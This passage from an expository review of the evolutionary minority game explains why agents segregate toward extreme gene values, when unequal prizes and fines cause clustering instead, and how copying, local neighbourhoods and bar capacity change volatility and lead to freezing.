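Johnson and colleagues used this small game to explain segregation. If each of the three agents can have a gene value of 0, ½ or 1, there are 27 possible arrangements. In 12 of them, the agents' points total -1: the six with one agent at each value, and the six with two agents at one end and one at the other. If only these 12 arrangements occurred, there would be 2.5 agents at each end for every one at ½. If all 27 occurred equally often, the three gene values would be equally common. Johnson and colleagues weighted the arrangements by the average points per agent and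 got 1.1 agents at each end for every one at ½.

So any preference for the better arrangements gives a U shape. But the depth of the U depends on the strength of the preference, which cannot be found by counting arrangements.

The three-agent game also shows how a different mutation rule can prevent segregation. Ceva had earlier tried a version in which an agent that lost too much drew its new gene value from near 1 - p instead of near p, and segregation almost disappeared. Burgos and Ceva explain this by starting with agents near 0, ½ and 1. When the agent near 0 has to change, it jumps to a value near 1, beside the other extreme agent. These two then lose almost every round, and the agent near ½ does better than either. Large mutations don't disrupt segregation as much if the new value can be anywhere, because then only some of the agents that leave one end land at the other.

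### The cost of an agent's own choice

In *Theory of the evolutionary minority game*, Lo, Hui and Johnson calculated how often an agent with gene value p wins in a crowd of any size. They compared the agent with an outsider, who bets on which side will win but isn't counted on either side.

The outsider has the same gene value p and makes its own random choices. Over many rounds, the predicted side wins half the time, so following the prediction and opposing it are equally likely to win. The outsider therefore wins half the time, whatever its gene value.

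The agent and the outsider have the same chance of winning unless the other N - 1 agents split evenly, in which case the agent is certain to lose. The outsider wins such a round if it bets on the side that the agent did not choose. This happens when one of them follows the past and the other opposes it. Each of the two ways this can occur has probability p(1 - p), so the outsider wins with probability 2p(1 - p).

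Let G be the probability that the others split evenly. Then

chance of winning = ½ - 2p(1 - p)G.

The subtracted term, the self-impact, is largest for p = ½, where it equals G/2, and zero for p = 0 and p = 1. In the three-agent game, the two extreme agents always split evenly, so G = 1 for the cautious agent, and the formula correctly gives that agent no chance of winning.

Extreme agents incur no penalty, even though they also lose whenever the others split evenly. Against 100 coin-tossers, an agent with p = 1 loses as often as it would by tossing a coin itself. Its choice makes the followers outnumber the opposers by one on average, so the predicted side wins only 46% of the time.

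The derivation avoids this by assuming that both sides win equally often when the agent itself is included in the count. This is reasonable in the evolutionary game because the other agents adapt. If the predicted side wins less than half the time, agents that mostly follow the predictor lose points faster than agents that mostly oppose it. They therefore give up their gene values sooner, and the population shifts towards opposing the predictor until both sides win equally often again. The other agents can adjust in this way to an agent that always does the same thing, but not to one that chooses by coin toss, because its past choices give no hint of its next one.

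Lo and colleagues checked the formula by counting wins in simulations with 51, 101 and 201 agents, and the agreement was good.

### From winning chances to lifespans

An agent that wins with probability w gains w points and loses 1 - w points in an average round, a net loss of 1 - 2w. The average time it takes to lose |d| points is therefore

L(p) = |d| / (1 - 2w) = |d| / (4p(1 - p)G).

(In the paper by Lo and colleagues, the symbol for the winning probability appears on the left of this formula by mistake.)

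The lifespans determine the distribution of gene values. Once the distribution stops changing, each small range of gene values gains as many agents per round as it loses. Mutation steps are equally likely in both directions and the boundaries reflect, so this balance holds if agents leave every range at the same rate. That rate is the number of agents in the range divided by their lifespan, so the number of agents with gene value p is proportional to the lifespan L(p), and therefore to 1/(p(1 - p)).

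If the gene values of 101 agents are evenly spread, G is about 0.10. With a threshold of -4, the formula gives these results:

| Gene value | Chance of winning | Points lost per round | Lifespan in rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 45.1% | 0.098 | 41 |
| 0.25 or 0.75 | 46.3% | 0.073 | 55 |
| 0.1 or 0.9 | 48.2% | 0.035 | 114 |
| 0.05 or 0.95 | 49.1% | 0.019 | 215 |
| 0.01 or 0.99 | 49.8% | 0.004 | 1,030 |

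Small differences in the chance of winning greatly change how long an agent keeps its gene value, because that time depends on how far the chance is below 50%. An agent with a gene value of 0.1 wins only three more rounds in a hundred than an agent with a value of 0.5, but it keeps its value nearly three times as long.

These figures describe an evenly spread crowd, but agents then move to the ends. As they do, fewer of them choose at random and even splits become more common. G rises to about 0.11, and a cautious agent then lasts about 36 rounds. To find the final distribution, Lo and colleagues start with a guess, calculate the winning chances it implies, turn these into lifespans and a new distribution, and repeat until the distribution stops changing. The results for 51 and 101 agents are close to the simulations.

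The formula also explains why so few of the settings matter. It does not include the history or the mutation step. The threshold multiplies every lifespan by the same factor, so the proportions stay the same. Crowd size enters only through G, which falls roughly as 1/√N, so a crowd four times as large has lifespans about twice as long and the same U shape. The formula is not exact, since Burgos and Ceva saw a moderate dependence on the threshold in their simulations, and in small crowds the height of the peaks depended on the number of agents. With 101 agents, the peaks were already close to their height in a very large crowd.

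Agents change their gene values at random when they have lost too much, and they collect at the extreme values because they lose most slowly there, without ever learning that these values are better. Johnson and colleagues concluded that an agent should behave in an extreme way to flourish in such a population. "Flourish" overstates this, since under the formula an agent can at best break even.

### Agents at the two ends

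At p = 0 and p = 1, the formula gives a winning chance of exactly ½, no average loss and an infinite lifespan. It must be wrong close to these values, because the area under the curve 1/(p(1 - p)) is infinite, which would put practically every agent at 0 or 1. In the simulations, both the peaks and the lifespans are finite.

How long an agent keeps its gene value depends partly on luck. The score of an agent that wins exactly half the time is a random walk, which eventually reaches the threshold. Hod's *Time-Dependent Random Walks and the Theory of Complex Adaptive Systems* shows that the chance of not yet having reached it falls as one over the square root of the number of rounds. With a threshold of -4, about one in ten such agents keeps its gene value for at least 1,000 rounds, and about one in a hundred keeps it for at least 100,000. Every such agent changes eventually, but a few lifespans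 are so long that the average is infinite. A simulation records a finite average because it stops after a limited number of rounds.

Extreme agents also win slightly less than half the time. Chen, Wang and Yuan, in *Theory of Phase Transition in the Evolutionary Minority Game*, point out that the groups at the two ends are rarely the same size. The larger group loses more often, and because it has more members, its losses outweigh the smaller group's wins. This disadvantage is too small to undo segregation when the prize and fine are equal, but it does undo it when the fine is larger than the prize.

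Finally, hardly any agent has a gene value of exactly 0 or 1. An agent at p = 0 that has to change its value draws a new one between 0 and 0.1. At 0.05, the middle of that range, the expected lifespan is 215 rounds, which is long but finite.

### A rival theory

D'hulst and Rodgers (1999) had already proposed a theory of segregation in *The Hamming Distance in the Minority Game*. They derived the rule that the number of agents at each gene value is proportional to their lifespan, and Lo and colleagues adopted it. The two theories predict different win rates for cautious agents.

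D'hulst and Rodgers described a slightly different game, in which each agent has its own fixed table, as in 1997, and the gene value is the probability of following that table. They measured the difference between two tables by the Hamming distance, the share of histories for which the tables list different sides. For example, RLLR and RLRL differ in two of four entries, so their distance is ½.

Because an agent that sometimes does the opposite of its table has no single table to compare, D'hulst and Rodgers gave it an average one. If sides L and R count as 0 and 1, the average table of an agent with p = 0.8 has 0.8 wherever its original table has R and 0.2 wherever the original has L. A cautious agent's average table has ½ everywhere. If the agents' values of p are evenly spread, the distance between a cautious agent's average table and another agent's is ¼ on average. D'hulst and Rodgers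 took this to be the probability that the two agents choose different sides.

In a game with 101 agents, an agent wins only if at least 51 of the other 100 choose the opposite side. If each does so with probability ¼, about 25 usually will, and a cautious agent will almost never win.

An agent that tosses a fair coin disagrees with any other agent half the time. The theory is wrong here because it compares averages. Two coin-tossers have identical average tables, so the theory puts the distance between them at zero, although they choose different sides in half of all rounds.

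The predicted distribution of gene values, a U with a flat bottom, nevertheless looks plausible, and D'hulst and Rodgers judged that it agreed very well with their simulations. Lo and colleagues note that very different winning chances can produce similar distributions, so the winning chances are a better test. The rival theory clearly fails this test, because cautious agents in the simulations win just under half of their rounds.

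Hui and colleagues also simulated the game with private tables. With short memories, its distribution was close to that of the original game, but it became flatter as the memory grew to ten rounds. The theory of D'hulst and Rodgers does not include this effect of memory, so it does not describe their own version of the game either. A gene value is useful only if "follow" and "oppose" mean much the same thing to everyone. Hui and colleagues attribute the flattening to the tables being mostly unrelated when memories are long, so agents can no longer adapt to each other.

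One of D'hulst and Rodgers's conclusions does hold up. They found that 1,001 agents with a memory of five rounds did better in the 1997 game if they picked one of their tables at random each round than if they used the one with the best score. They also found that the agents would do better by keeping to one table than by switching to whichever had the best score. Agents near p = 0 or p = 1 in the evolutionary game come close to keeping to one table, much like the frozen agents of the 1997 game.

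### From gene values to volatility

The distribution of gene values also determines how unevenly the crowd splits. Count an agent as +1 if it follows the predictor and as -1 if it opposes it. The sum over all agents is the imbalance A, apart from its sign, which does not matter once A is squared. An agent with gene value p contributes 2p - 1 on average, with a variance of 4p(1 - p). The agents make their random choices independently, so the variances add up. The mean square of A is this total variance plus the square of A's average:

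mean square of A = 4N × (average of p(1 - p)) + N<sup>2</sup> × (2 × mean p - 1)<sup>2</sup>.

Burgos, Ceva and Perazzo proved an equivalent identity for the number of agents on one side in *Thermal Treatment of the Minority Game*. Dividing by N gives the volatility. The part with p(1 - p) comes from individual agents being unpredictable, and it disappears if every agent's p is 0 or 1. The other part comes from the crowd leaning towards following or opposing the past.

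A small shift in the agents' mean gene value raises volatility a lot. With 101 agents, a mean of 0.55 instead of 0.50 adds 1 to the volatility, which is as much as the total volatility when every agent chooses by coin toss.

| Gene values of 101 agents | Volatility | Winners per round |
|---|---|---|
| All at 0.5 | 1 | 46.5 |
| Evenly spaced, mean 0.5 | 0.67 | 47.2 |
| U shape after evolution | about 0.5 | 47.7 |
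| 51 at one end, 50 at the other | 0.01 | 50 |

The value for the evolved crowd comes from simulations reported by Burgos, Ceva and Perazzo in *Order and disorder in the Local Evolutionary Minority Game*. Evolution halves the volatility compared with coin-tossing but adds only about one winner per round.

The evenly spaced crowd in the table has a mean gene value of exactly one half. If gene values are drawn at random, the mean is usually about 0.03 away from one half, which raises the volatility on average by ⅓, from about 0.67 to 1. Diversity alone therefore does not lower the volatility below 1. The agents have to bring the mean to one half, which lowers the volatility to about 0.67, and then segregate, which lowers it to about 0.5.

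Burgos and colleagues found the same two stages when they replaced the agents' random changes with a central planner, who adjusts all the gene values at once in whatever direction reduces the mean square of A fastest. The mean reaches its target quickly, then each gene value drifts from the middle towards 0 or 1 about N times more slowly. They call the result equivalent to that of the uncoordinated agents. The general shape is the same, but a planner could get close to the bottom row of the table, while the agents stop well short of it because those at the ends keep hitting the threshold and wandering back through the middle, where they choose almost at random.

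The evolutionary game gives more consistent results than the 1997 game. With 101 agents and a memory of two rounds, crowds in the 1997 game pushed the volatility up to about 8, while in the evolutionary game it stays near 0.5 for any memory length. At the best memory length, however, the fixed-table agents of the 1997 game do better, with a volatility of about 0.11 in the theory for very large numbers of agents.

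The evolutionary agents can also do better if they pay attention to fewer of the others. Burgos and colleagues placed 501 agents on a ring, where each agent won if it was in the minority among its neighbours and lost otherwise. When they also reset all the scores to zero from time to time, so that agents with many points did not become stuck, the volatility of the whole crowd fell to about 0.25. If each neighbourhood consists of an agent and the two next to it, gene values that alternate between 0 and 1 around the ring make nearly everyone a local winner and divide the whole crowd almost evenly. With larger neighbourhoods, the agents formed alternating blocks instead. This order disappeared as the neighbourhoods grew to include the whole ring, as in the original game.

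## Unequal prizes and fines: when cautious agents outlast extreme ones

In the 1999 game, agents gain one point for winning and lose one for losing. In *Self-Segregation vs. Clustering in the Evolutionary Minority Game*, Hod and Nakar (2002) kept the fine at one point but changed the prize to R points, so R is the prize-to-fine ratio. They had in mind situations where a failure loses more than a success gains. For example, a temporary worker who gets stuck in traffic may lose the job, but earns only a day's pay by arriving on time.

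R does not affect which side wins a round, and the group still does best when it splits as evenly as possible. A smaller prize makes scores fall faster, so agents reach the threshold and change their gene values more often.

Hod and Nakar simulated 10,001 agents with a threshold of -4, averaging ten runs of 100,000 rounds. At R = 1, the agents segregated toward the extremes, giving the usual U-shaped distribution of gene values. At R = 0.992, the distribution was M-shaped, with two peaks in from the ends and the fewest agents at 0 and 1. Cutting the prize by 3%, to R = 0.971, made the agents cluster around a single peak at one half, and cautious agents kept their gene values longest.

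The mean gene value also oscillated around one half, and the oscillations grew larger and faster as R fell. In runs with 1,001 agents, efficiency at low R was well below that of coin-tossers, so the agents would have done better not to adapt.

Efficiency was highest when R was slightly above 1. It fell with much larger prizes, because agents could keep their scores up without dividing evenly and had little reason to change. Yuan and Chen, in *Evolutionary Dynamics and the Phase Structure of the Minority Game*, found a similar optimum, with the smallest swings at some R above 1, in a game with fixed tables where an agent that lost too much drew new tables at random. With a memory of one or two rounds, the agents in that game could reach the most even split possible.

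### The three-agent calculation

Hod and Nakar explained the transition by extending the three-agent count of Johnson and colleagues. Each agent has a gene value of 0, ½ or 1, and Hod and Nakar kept only the 19 arrangements in which the mean gene value lies between ⅓ and ⅔. In 12 of these, every round has exactly one winner, and the average payoff per agent is (R - 2)/3. In the other seven, at least two agents toss coins, a quarter of the rounds have no winner, and the average payoff is (R - 3)/4.

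For R below 2, both payoffs are negative. Hod and Nakar weighted each arrangement by the inverse of its average loss, which gives

agents at each end for every agent at ½ = (53 - 19R)/(58 - 26R).

This ratio is 1.06 at R = 1 and falls to 1 at R = 5/7, or about 0.71. At lower values of R, cautious agents are more common than extreme ones.

The calculation gets the direction of the effect right but little else. Even if winners gain nothing, it puts 0.91 agents at each end for every one at ½, an excess in the middle too small to call a cluster. This excess comes from leaving out the most lopsided arrangements. Efficiency in the calculation never falls below 91%, compared with 75% for three agents tossing coins, so it cannot explain why large crowds do worse than chance. It also cannot produce swings, because it counts only fixed arrangements.

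### Why the gene values swing

Nakar and Hod, in *Temporal oscillations and phase transitions in the evolutionary minority game*, attribute the swings to a delay. When the mean gene value is below one half, most agents tend to oppose the predictor, and agents with values above one half usually win. Those below it lose points until they reach the threshold and draw new values. Some of the new values are above one half, so the mean rises.

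When the mean passes one half, the agents above one half start to lose. They can take several losses before changing, because they have points saved from winning rounds, while many agents below one half are still close to the threshold and may need only one more loss to change. Agents therefore keep moving upwards for a while, and the mean overshoots. The movement reverses once the agents above one half use up their points.

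With 10,001 agents and R = 1, the winning chance of an agent at p = 0 swung between about 0.2 and 0.8, completing a cycle about every 40 rounds. At R = 0.8, it swung almost all the way between 0 and 1, with a cycle of about ten rounds. In both cases, an agent at p = ½ had a nearly constant chance of winning.

Nakar and Hod then compared two imaginary agents. One alternates strictly between winning and losing, like an extreme agent in a swinging population. The other, steadier agent wins each round with probability 0.495, like a cautious agent. If the prize is zero and the first lost point forces a change, the alternating agent lasts one round if it starts with a loss and two if it starts with a win, for an average of 1.5. The steadier agent lasts an average of 1.98 rounds. If the prize equals the fine and the threshold is -4, the alternating agent never has to change, while the steadier one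 eventually does.

Hod generalized this comparison into a result about random walks. When the fine is larger than the prize, an agent must win more than 1/(1 + R) of its rounds to keep its score from falling, which is 50.7% at R = 0.971. An agent whose wins and losses alternate cannot win that often. An agent with a constant chance of winning can get lucky, so it is more likely to survive very long, even though its average chance of winning is slightly lower.

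Hod's theory gives two critical values of R, with the M shape between them, and both approach 1 as the number of agents grows. For 10,001 agents, if the winning chance at the ends swings by 0.45, the critical values are about 0.971 and 0.991, close to those in the simulations. But the size of the swing is an input to the theory, and the critical values depend heavily on it. With the swing of 0.3 seen at R = 1, the upper one would be about 0.93.

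### The dispute over new gene values

Hod and Nakar's 2002 paper did not state how an agent chose its new gene value. Burgos, Ceva and Perazzo report in *Comment on "Self-Segregation versus Clustering in the Evolutionary Minority Game"* (2003) that Hod told them agents drew it from anywhere between 0 and 1. In the usual game, the new value lies within 0.1 of the old one.

Burgos and colleagues ran each rule 100 times for a million rounds, with 10,001 agents and a threshold of -4. They concluded that the new rule was mainly responsible for the transition. They also noted that they had studied unequal prizes before without finding clustering. In small groups, for instance, Burgos and Ceva had found strong segregation when the prize equalled the fine and only weak segregation when winners gained nothing.

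Drawing values from the whole range does not cause clustering by itself, since Hui and colleagues had allowed equally large mutations at R = 1 and still found a U shape. Clustering requires a low prize together with either large jumps or something that has the same effect.

Hod and Nakar answered in *Strategy updating rules and strategy distributions in dynamical multiagent systems* with simulations that varied the mutation step and the boundary conditions. They tried both the reflecting boundaries of the 1999 game and periodic ones, which join the ends of the scale from 0 to 1 to form a circle. With periodic boundaries, an agent at 0.97 that draws a step of +0.05 lands at 0.02 and goes from nearly always following the predictor to nearly always opposing it.

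At R = 0.8 and with mutation steps of up to 0.1, reflecting boundaries gave an almost flat distribution. Periodic boundaries gave peaks at 0.1 and 0.9, a nearly flat stretch between them, and few agents at the ends. When Hod and Nakar lowered the prize further, with R as small as 0.1, they also found a single peak at one half with periodic boundaries. In other runs at R = 0.7 with reflecting boundaries, efficiency fell steadily as the mutation step grew.

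On these results, Burgos and colleagues were right that the sharp peak at one half depended on an unusual revision rule, and Hod and Nakar were right that a low prize undermines segregation even when agents change in small steps. But the single peak that Hod and Nakar showed with small steps relied on periodic boundaries, which let some agents make the largest possible change in behaviour. Under the 1999 rules, their data show segregation fading into an even spread, a weaker result than clustering.

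The two sides also disagreed about how the mean moved. Burgos and colleagues regarded its movements as small random fluctuations, like thermal fluctuations in a physical system. Hod and Nakar found regular swings in all three versions they compared at R = 0.8, though the swings were smaller and slower with reflecting boundaries. Hod and Nakar had the better evidence on this point, at least for low prizes.

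The dispute might have been shorter if both sides had given more weight to *Self-organization, resources and strategies in a minority game* (Ceva, 1999). The paper had already shown how much the revision rule matters, using a rule that sent losing agents to the opposite end of the scale. In another version, every agent that lost too much drew a new value near 0.8. Most agents collected there, and any agent still below one half kept winning.

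### Two penalties

Chen and colleagues explained the transition with a model of three groups. One group always follows the predictor, one always opposes it, and the cautious agents do either with equal probability. An agent that wins exactly half the time loses (1 - R)/2 points per round on average, whichever group it belongs to. Each group also incurs its own additional penalty.

The cautious agents' penalty is self-impact, which costs them most when the two extreme groups are equal in size and the coin-tossers decide the outcome. If there are M cautious agents and one extreme group has E more members than the other, the penalty per round is

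(1 + R)/√(2πM) × exp(-E<sup>2</sup>/(2M)).

The extreme agents pay because the larger of their two groups loses more often. Averaged over all of them, the penalty per round is

(1 + R)/2 × (E / number of extreme agents) × (difference between the two groups' chances of winning).

Suppose 10,001 agents are divided about equally among the three groups, and R is close to 1. If the two extreme groups are the same size, their members lose nothing on average, while each cautious agent loses about 0.014 points per round. If one extreme group has 65 more members than the other, a difference of only 1% of all extreme agents, the smaller group wins about 87% of the time, and extreme and cautious agents both lose about 0.007 points per round on average. Any larger difference makes the extreme agents worse off than the cautious ones.

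This account seems to contradict Hod's, in which extreme agents win half the time and cautious agents slightly less. The two accounts use different averages. Over a long period, each end of the scale wins about half the rounds, but more agents are at that end when it is losing than when it is winning, so the average extreme agent wins less than half the time.

### How large a crowd it takes

The difference between the extreme groups depends on how many agents change at once. An agent that loses (1 - R)/2 points per round reaches the threshold after 2|d|/(1 - R) rounds on average. For d = -4, that is about 276 rounds at R = 0.971 and 40 at R = 0.8.

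An extreme agent can only reach the threshold in a round that it loses, and each extreme group loses about half the rounds. A group of N/3 agents must therefore fit all its changes into half the rounds, and the number that change in a losing round is, on average,

(N/3) × (1 - R)/|d|.

With 10,001 agents, R = 0.971 and d = -4, this is about 24. Each batch tends to shrink the larger of the two extreme groups. This pulls the difference in their sizes back towards zero, but the difference overshoots by an amount that depends on the batch size.

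Averaged over these movements, the extreme agents' penalty is proportional to the batch size divided by N. The cautious agents' penalty is roughly proportional to 1/√N. The two are equal when the batch size is about √N, apart from a constant. Since the batch size is itself proportional to N(1 - R)/|d|, the transition occurs at

|d| = A<sub>0</sub>(1 - R)√N,

where A<sub>0</sub> is a constant. If the agents tolerate larger losses than this before changing, they segregate. If they tolerate less, they cluster. Solving for the number of agents gives a critical crowd size of (|d|/(A<sub>0</sub>(1 - R)))<sup>2</sup>. As R approaches 1 this grows without limit, so clustering disappears.

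For R = 0.971 and d = -4, a constant of 1 gives a critical size of about 19,000 agents. Chen and colleagues simulated six crowds of 101 to 10,001 agents with these settings. The distribution changed from a U shape in the smallest crowd to an inverted U in the largest, with an M shape near the transition. The actual critical size is therefore below 10,001, so the constant must be greater than about 1.4.

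The formula predicts how the transition moves much better than where it occurs. This doesn't contradict Chen and colleagues, who claim only that the constant is of order one. For three equal groups, their equations give a constant of about 0.3, which would put the critical size above 200,000. They note that using the average batch size underestimates the extreme agents' penalty. For the original game, they take the constant from simulations, and the predicted dependence on the threshold, the prize and the crowd size holds well.

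In *Theory of the Three-Group Evolutionary Minority Game*, Chen, Wang and Yuan explain why the three-group game itself departs from the formula. All the members of an extreme group win and lose together, so after a loss there may be nobody close enough to the threshold to change, while at other times many change in one round. These larger batches cause clustering in smaller populations. When the threshold is far from zero, the critical size in this version is proportional to d<sup>2</sup> and hardly depends on R. In the original game, gene values vary continuously, which spreads out the scores and removes the gaps between them.

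The theory also explains the dispute. Small mutation steps change the balance between followers and opposers only slightly, so they favour extreme agents, as Burgos and colleagues found. Periodic boundaries let some agents jump from one end to the other, which makes the shifts in this balance larger and favours cautious agents.

### Copying other agents

In the model described so far, an agent that gives up its gene value chooses a new one without learning from the others. Metzler and Horn, in *Evolutionary Minority Games*, argue that this is why such a small change in the prize can keep the crowd from reaching a better arrangement. If new values come from anywhere in the range, they land near one half as often as anywhere else. When few agents have values near one half, few can leave, so their number grows even if they do worse than average.

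In Metzler and Horn's version, an agent that reaches the threshold copies the gene value of another agent, chosen at random regardless of score, and adds a small random change. Successful gene values still spread, because agents that hold them rarely have to replace them and so remain available to be copied.

With 501 agents, a threshold of -10 and random changes of typical size 0.01, almost all the agents gathered at the two ends. Volatility was 0.021, compared with 0.31 for the original game with a large threshold. Smaller random changes reduced volatility further, but more slowly. When Metzler and Horn lowered the prize, the peaks widened and efficiency fell somewhat, but the population stayed segregated.

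The random changes are necessary because, if agents copy each other exactly, a gene value that nobody holds can never return, and the agents end up in a few groups determined by which values survived the early rounds. Metzler and Horn also tried a game with three options, in which the least crowded option wins. Agents that drew new probabilities at random barely specialised, while agents that copied others with small changes came to choose one option almost all the time.

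Copying has the opposite effect in the game with fixed tables. Morsky, Zhuang and Zhou (2023), in *Social and individual learning in the Minority Game*, let agents replace their worst table with another agent's best one. A table that did well spread quickly, then stopped working because too many agents held it. Volatility rose, and the variety of tables collapsed. In some runs with 101 agents, everyone ended up buying in every round because no remaining table would have led them to sell, so nobody could win again.

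(Morsky and colleagues measure volatility around the average imbalance, so a crowd locked in this way eventually registers as perfectly calm. By the mean square of A, its volatility is 101, the worst possible.)

The difference probably comes from what agents copy and when. Metzler and Horn's agents copy only after losing too much, and they choose whom to copy at random, so they are about as likely to copy a follower as an opposer. Morsky and colleagues' agents may copy in any round and take the table with the best score, so they converge on the same one. New variety helps here too. When agents both copied tables and replaced some with random ones, crowds with short memories had lower volatility than without copying.

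### Watching only the neighbours

Agents can also improve the result by using less information about the crowd. In the previous section's ring of 501 agents, volatility halved when each agent won or lost according to its own neighbourhood. Burgos, Ceva and Perazzo tested whether this depended on the ring in *The Evolutionary Minority Game with Local Coordination*. They placed 121 agents on a ring, on a square grid with its opposite edges joined, and on a random network, and kept prizes and fines equal on all three.

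Small neighbourhoods improved coordination in all three cases, again typically halving the volatility of the whole crowd. The distribution of gene values was still U-shaped, but almost no agents remained near one half. When a cautious agent's neighbours mostly choose one side, it has a clear reason to choose the other, so it soon stops being cautious.

With neighbourhoods of intermediate size on the ring and the grid, the result could be worse than in the original game. Most agents gained many points in a local minority and stopped changing, although the population as a whole was still far from evenly split. When Burgos and colleagues reset every score to zero every 500 rounds, local information gave lower volatility than the original game at every neighbourhood size they tried, even when each agent's count left out only two agents.

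On a larger grid of 961 agents, the gene values formed stripes of 0s and 1s. The stripes ran in different directions in different regions, and the agents that kept losing and changing their values were on the borders between regions. Copying produces a different kind of order, which does not require agents to have fixed positions. But in both cases, the revision rule helped the group more than any change in the prize did.

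### Depressed markets and confused traders

Hod and Nakar argue that traders in a depressed market usually lose more on a bad deal than they gain on a good one, and that people in difficulty become confused, indecisive and inclined to follow the majority. They interpret the clustering of gene values around one half as the same behaviour in the model.

An agent has no information about R, so it cannot become more hesitant because the prize is low. It draws a new number when its score reaches the threshold, and a low R makes this happen sooner, as does a threshold closer to zero. Crowd size also matters. With the same prize, fine and threshold, 101 agents segregate and 10,001 cluster. Clustering is therefore hard to interpret as the mood of a depressed market, because the same depression would have to make traders decisive in a small market and confused in a large one.

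Clustering does not require prizes smaller than fines. Hod and Nakar, in *Evolutionary Minority Game*, later made the two equal again but had agents judge themselves by a moving average of recent results. Agents that changed their gene values after small recent losses clustered around one half. More tolerant agents segregated, and the most patient formed a W-shaped distribution. This fits Chen and colleagues' explanation that the apparent confusion comes from rapid adaptation.

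Clustering also does not mean following the majority. Two agents with gene values of one half agree in half of all rounds, as two independent coin-tossers do, whereas two agents at the same end of the scale agree every time. Hod and Nakar inferred a desire to join the majority because gene values were closer together than in an even spread, but similar gene values near one half do not produce similar choices.

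Hod and Nakar also suggest that confusion prevents the agents from using their resources well. But the agents do worse than coin-tossers only when their mean gene value moves away from one half, not when they gather there. The poor results at low R therefore come from swings of the whole population, in which many agents lean the same way at once. These swings affect the cautious agents least.

A falling market is also an imperfect comparison because it hurts people who hold the asset and benefits those who have sold it. In the game, the prize and the fine are the same on both sides, so a low R hurts buyers and sellers equally. A tax on profits, which Hod and Nakar also mention, is a closer match because it reduces the gain from a good trade whichever side the trader took.

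The simulations show that if many agents abandon their behaviour after modest losses and replace it with something very different, they can make the crowd less stable than it would be if everyone chose at random. The simulations cannot show whether real traders do this more often when markets are depressed. Answering that would require records of individual decisions in good and bad periods, showing how soon people changed their methods after losing money and whether their choices then became more random.

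## Scarce and plentiful resources: when adaptation stops

However small the prize, the less crowded side still wins. To change that, we can replace "fewer than half" with a capacity C, the largest number of agents that can choose the contested option and still win. If at most C agents go to the bar, those who go win. If more go, those who stay at home win. El Farol had room for 60 people out of 100, and the minority game with 101 agents has C = 50. (Johnson's 2026 experiment with small language models, covered in a later section, also varies C.)

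Results for plentiful resources also apply to scarce ones. If the bar has room for 20 of 101 agents, staying at home wins whenever at most 80 agents stay, so home can be treated as a plentiful resource with room for 80.

### Fixed tables

Johnson, Hui and colleagues varied the bar's capacity, C, in the 1997 game in *Minority game with arbitrary cutoffs* (1999). The agents learned only whether the bar had been overcrowded. When C was close to half the number of agents, the game behaved much as before. At lower capacities, runs with identical settings fell into two groups with different average attendance, and attendance was far steadier in one group than in the other. This division disappeared when the agents received a random history instead of the real one.

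*Transitions in collective response in multi-agent models of competing populations* (Chan, Lo and colleagues, 2005), a later theory of the same game, shows how a run can get stuck. Suppose the bar has been overcrowded for as many rounds as the agents remember. They all look up the same row of their tables, and they keep using that row as long as the bar stays overcrowded. Tables that list "stay" in that row gain a point every round, so any agent that holds one soon uses it permanently. Only agents whose two tables both list "go" there, about a quarter of all agents, still go. If C is below N/4, these agents keep the bar overcrowded forever. By symmetry, if C is above 3N/4, the bar always has room.

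With 101 agents, about 25 hold two "go" tables, but the number varies by about four from one deal to the next. If the bar has room for 30, roughly one deal in nine leaves more than 30 agents who must go. Those runs can lock while the others keep fluctuating, which would produce two groups of runs. A random history breaks the lock because it sends the agents to a different row each round. Cavagna's finding that random histories leave the swings unchanged in a crowd of 101 therefore does not hold for every capacity.

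As capacity C rises from one half to three-quarters of the number of agents N, attendance changes in steps. Chan, Lo and colleagues analysed the case of a one-round memory in *Plateaux formation, abrupt transitions, and fractional states in a competitive population*. The bar is overcrowded in half of all rounds if C is below 11N/16, in a quarter if C is between 11N/16 and 3N/4, and never if C is higher. Adding seats within a step has no effect on how often agents win. On the last step, three-quarters of the agents always win, and the rest always lose because both of their tables prescribe staying away. With three tables each, only one agent in eight would always lose, and the last step would start at 7N/8.

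### The evolutionary game away from one half

Johnson, Leonard and colleagues (2000) found in *Evolutionary freezing in a competitive population* that agents in the evolutionary game can stop adapting altogether, even though they can always draw a new gene value.

The simulations used 1,001 agents with a memory of three rounds and a threshold of -4. Agents whose scores fell below the threshold drew new gene values between 0 and 1. As capacity rose from half the number of agents, average attendance also rose but stayed below capacity, and its fluctuations grew rapidly. At a capacity of about 75%, both changed abruptly. Above that point, neither changed as capacity increased further.

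The growing fluctuations below 75% come from the shared predictor. In the original game, it doesn't matter which side is predicted, but it does when the bar has room for 700 of the 1,001 agents. If 600 agents follow a prediction of "go", they all find room and win. If they follow a prediction of "stay", they lose, because the other 401 go and the bar still has room.

In *Memory and self-induced shocks in an evolutionary population competing for limited resources*, Kay and Johnson found that the mean gene value settles very close to the capacity, at about 0.7 if there is room for 70% of the agents. Attendance is then about 70% when the predictor is "go" and 30% when it is "stay". Since the predictor is "go" in about three-quarters of the rounds, average attendance is 60%, with a standard deviation of 17 percentage points. With 1,001 agents, that standard deviation is about 170 agents, compared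 with 16 if every agent tossed a coin.

The three-quarters figure comes from how the table updates. After a prediction of "stay", the bar always has room, so the entry changes to "go". A prediction of "go" brings attendance close to capacity and is right about two times in three. If f is the share of "go" predictions, then f = (1 - f) + ⅔f, which gives f = ¾. An earlier theory by Lo assumed that "go" was right only half the time, which gives f = ⅔. Kay and Johnson traced the difference to the mean gene value, which lies about 0.002 below the capacity in their simulations.

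Another version had no predictor, and the gene value was the probability of going. Attendance stayed close to capacity with much smaller swings, and the highest total score the agents could reach was twice as large. A shared memory is therefore harmless when C is half the number of agents, but it hurts them at other capacities in this range.

### How the freeze happens

Suppose C is far below half the number of agents. The agents' gene values start with a mean of about one half, so about half of them go whatever the predictor is, and the bar is overcrowded. After a few rounds, the predictor is always "stay".

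An agent with gene value p now stays at home with probability p, and staying at home always wins. It therefore gains 2p - 1 points per round on average. If p is below one half, its score falls until it has to draw a new value. If p is above one half, its score tends to rise, and the chance that it ever reaches a threshold of -4 is ((1 - p)/p)<sup>4</sup>. This is 20% for p = 0.6, 1.2% for p = 0.75 and 0.02% for p = 0.9. The chance also shrinks as the agent accumulates points. Agents that reach the threshold draw new values until they find one they can keep, and eventually nobody changes.

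In simulations, Johnson and colleagues found agents at every gene value when capacity was two percentage points below the threshold for freezing. When capacity was two points above the threshold, they found no agents with gene values below one half, and the average lifespan was as long as the simulation.

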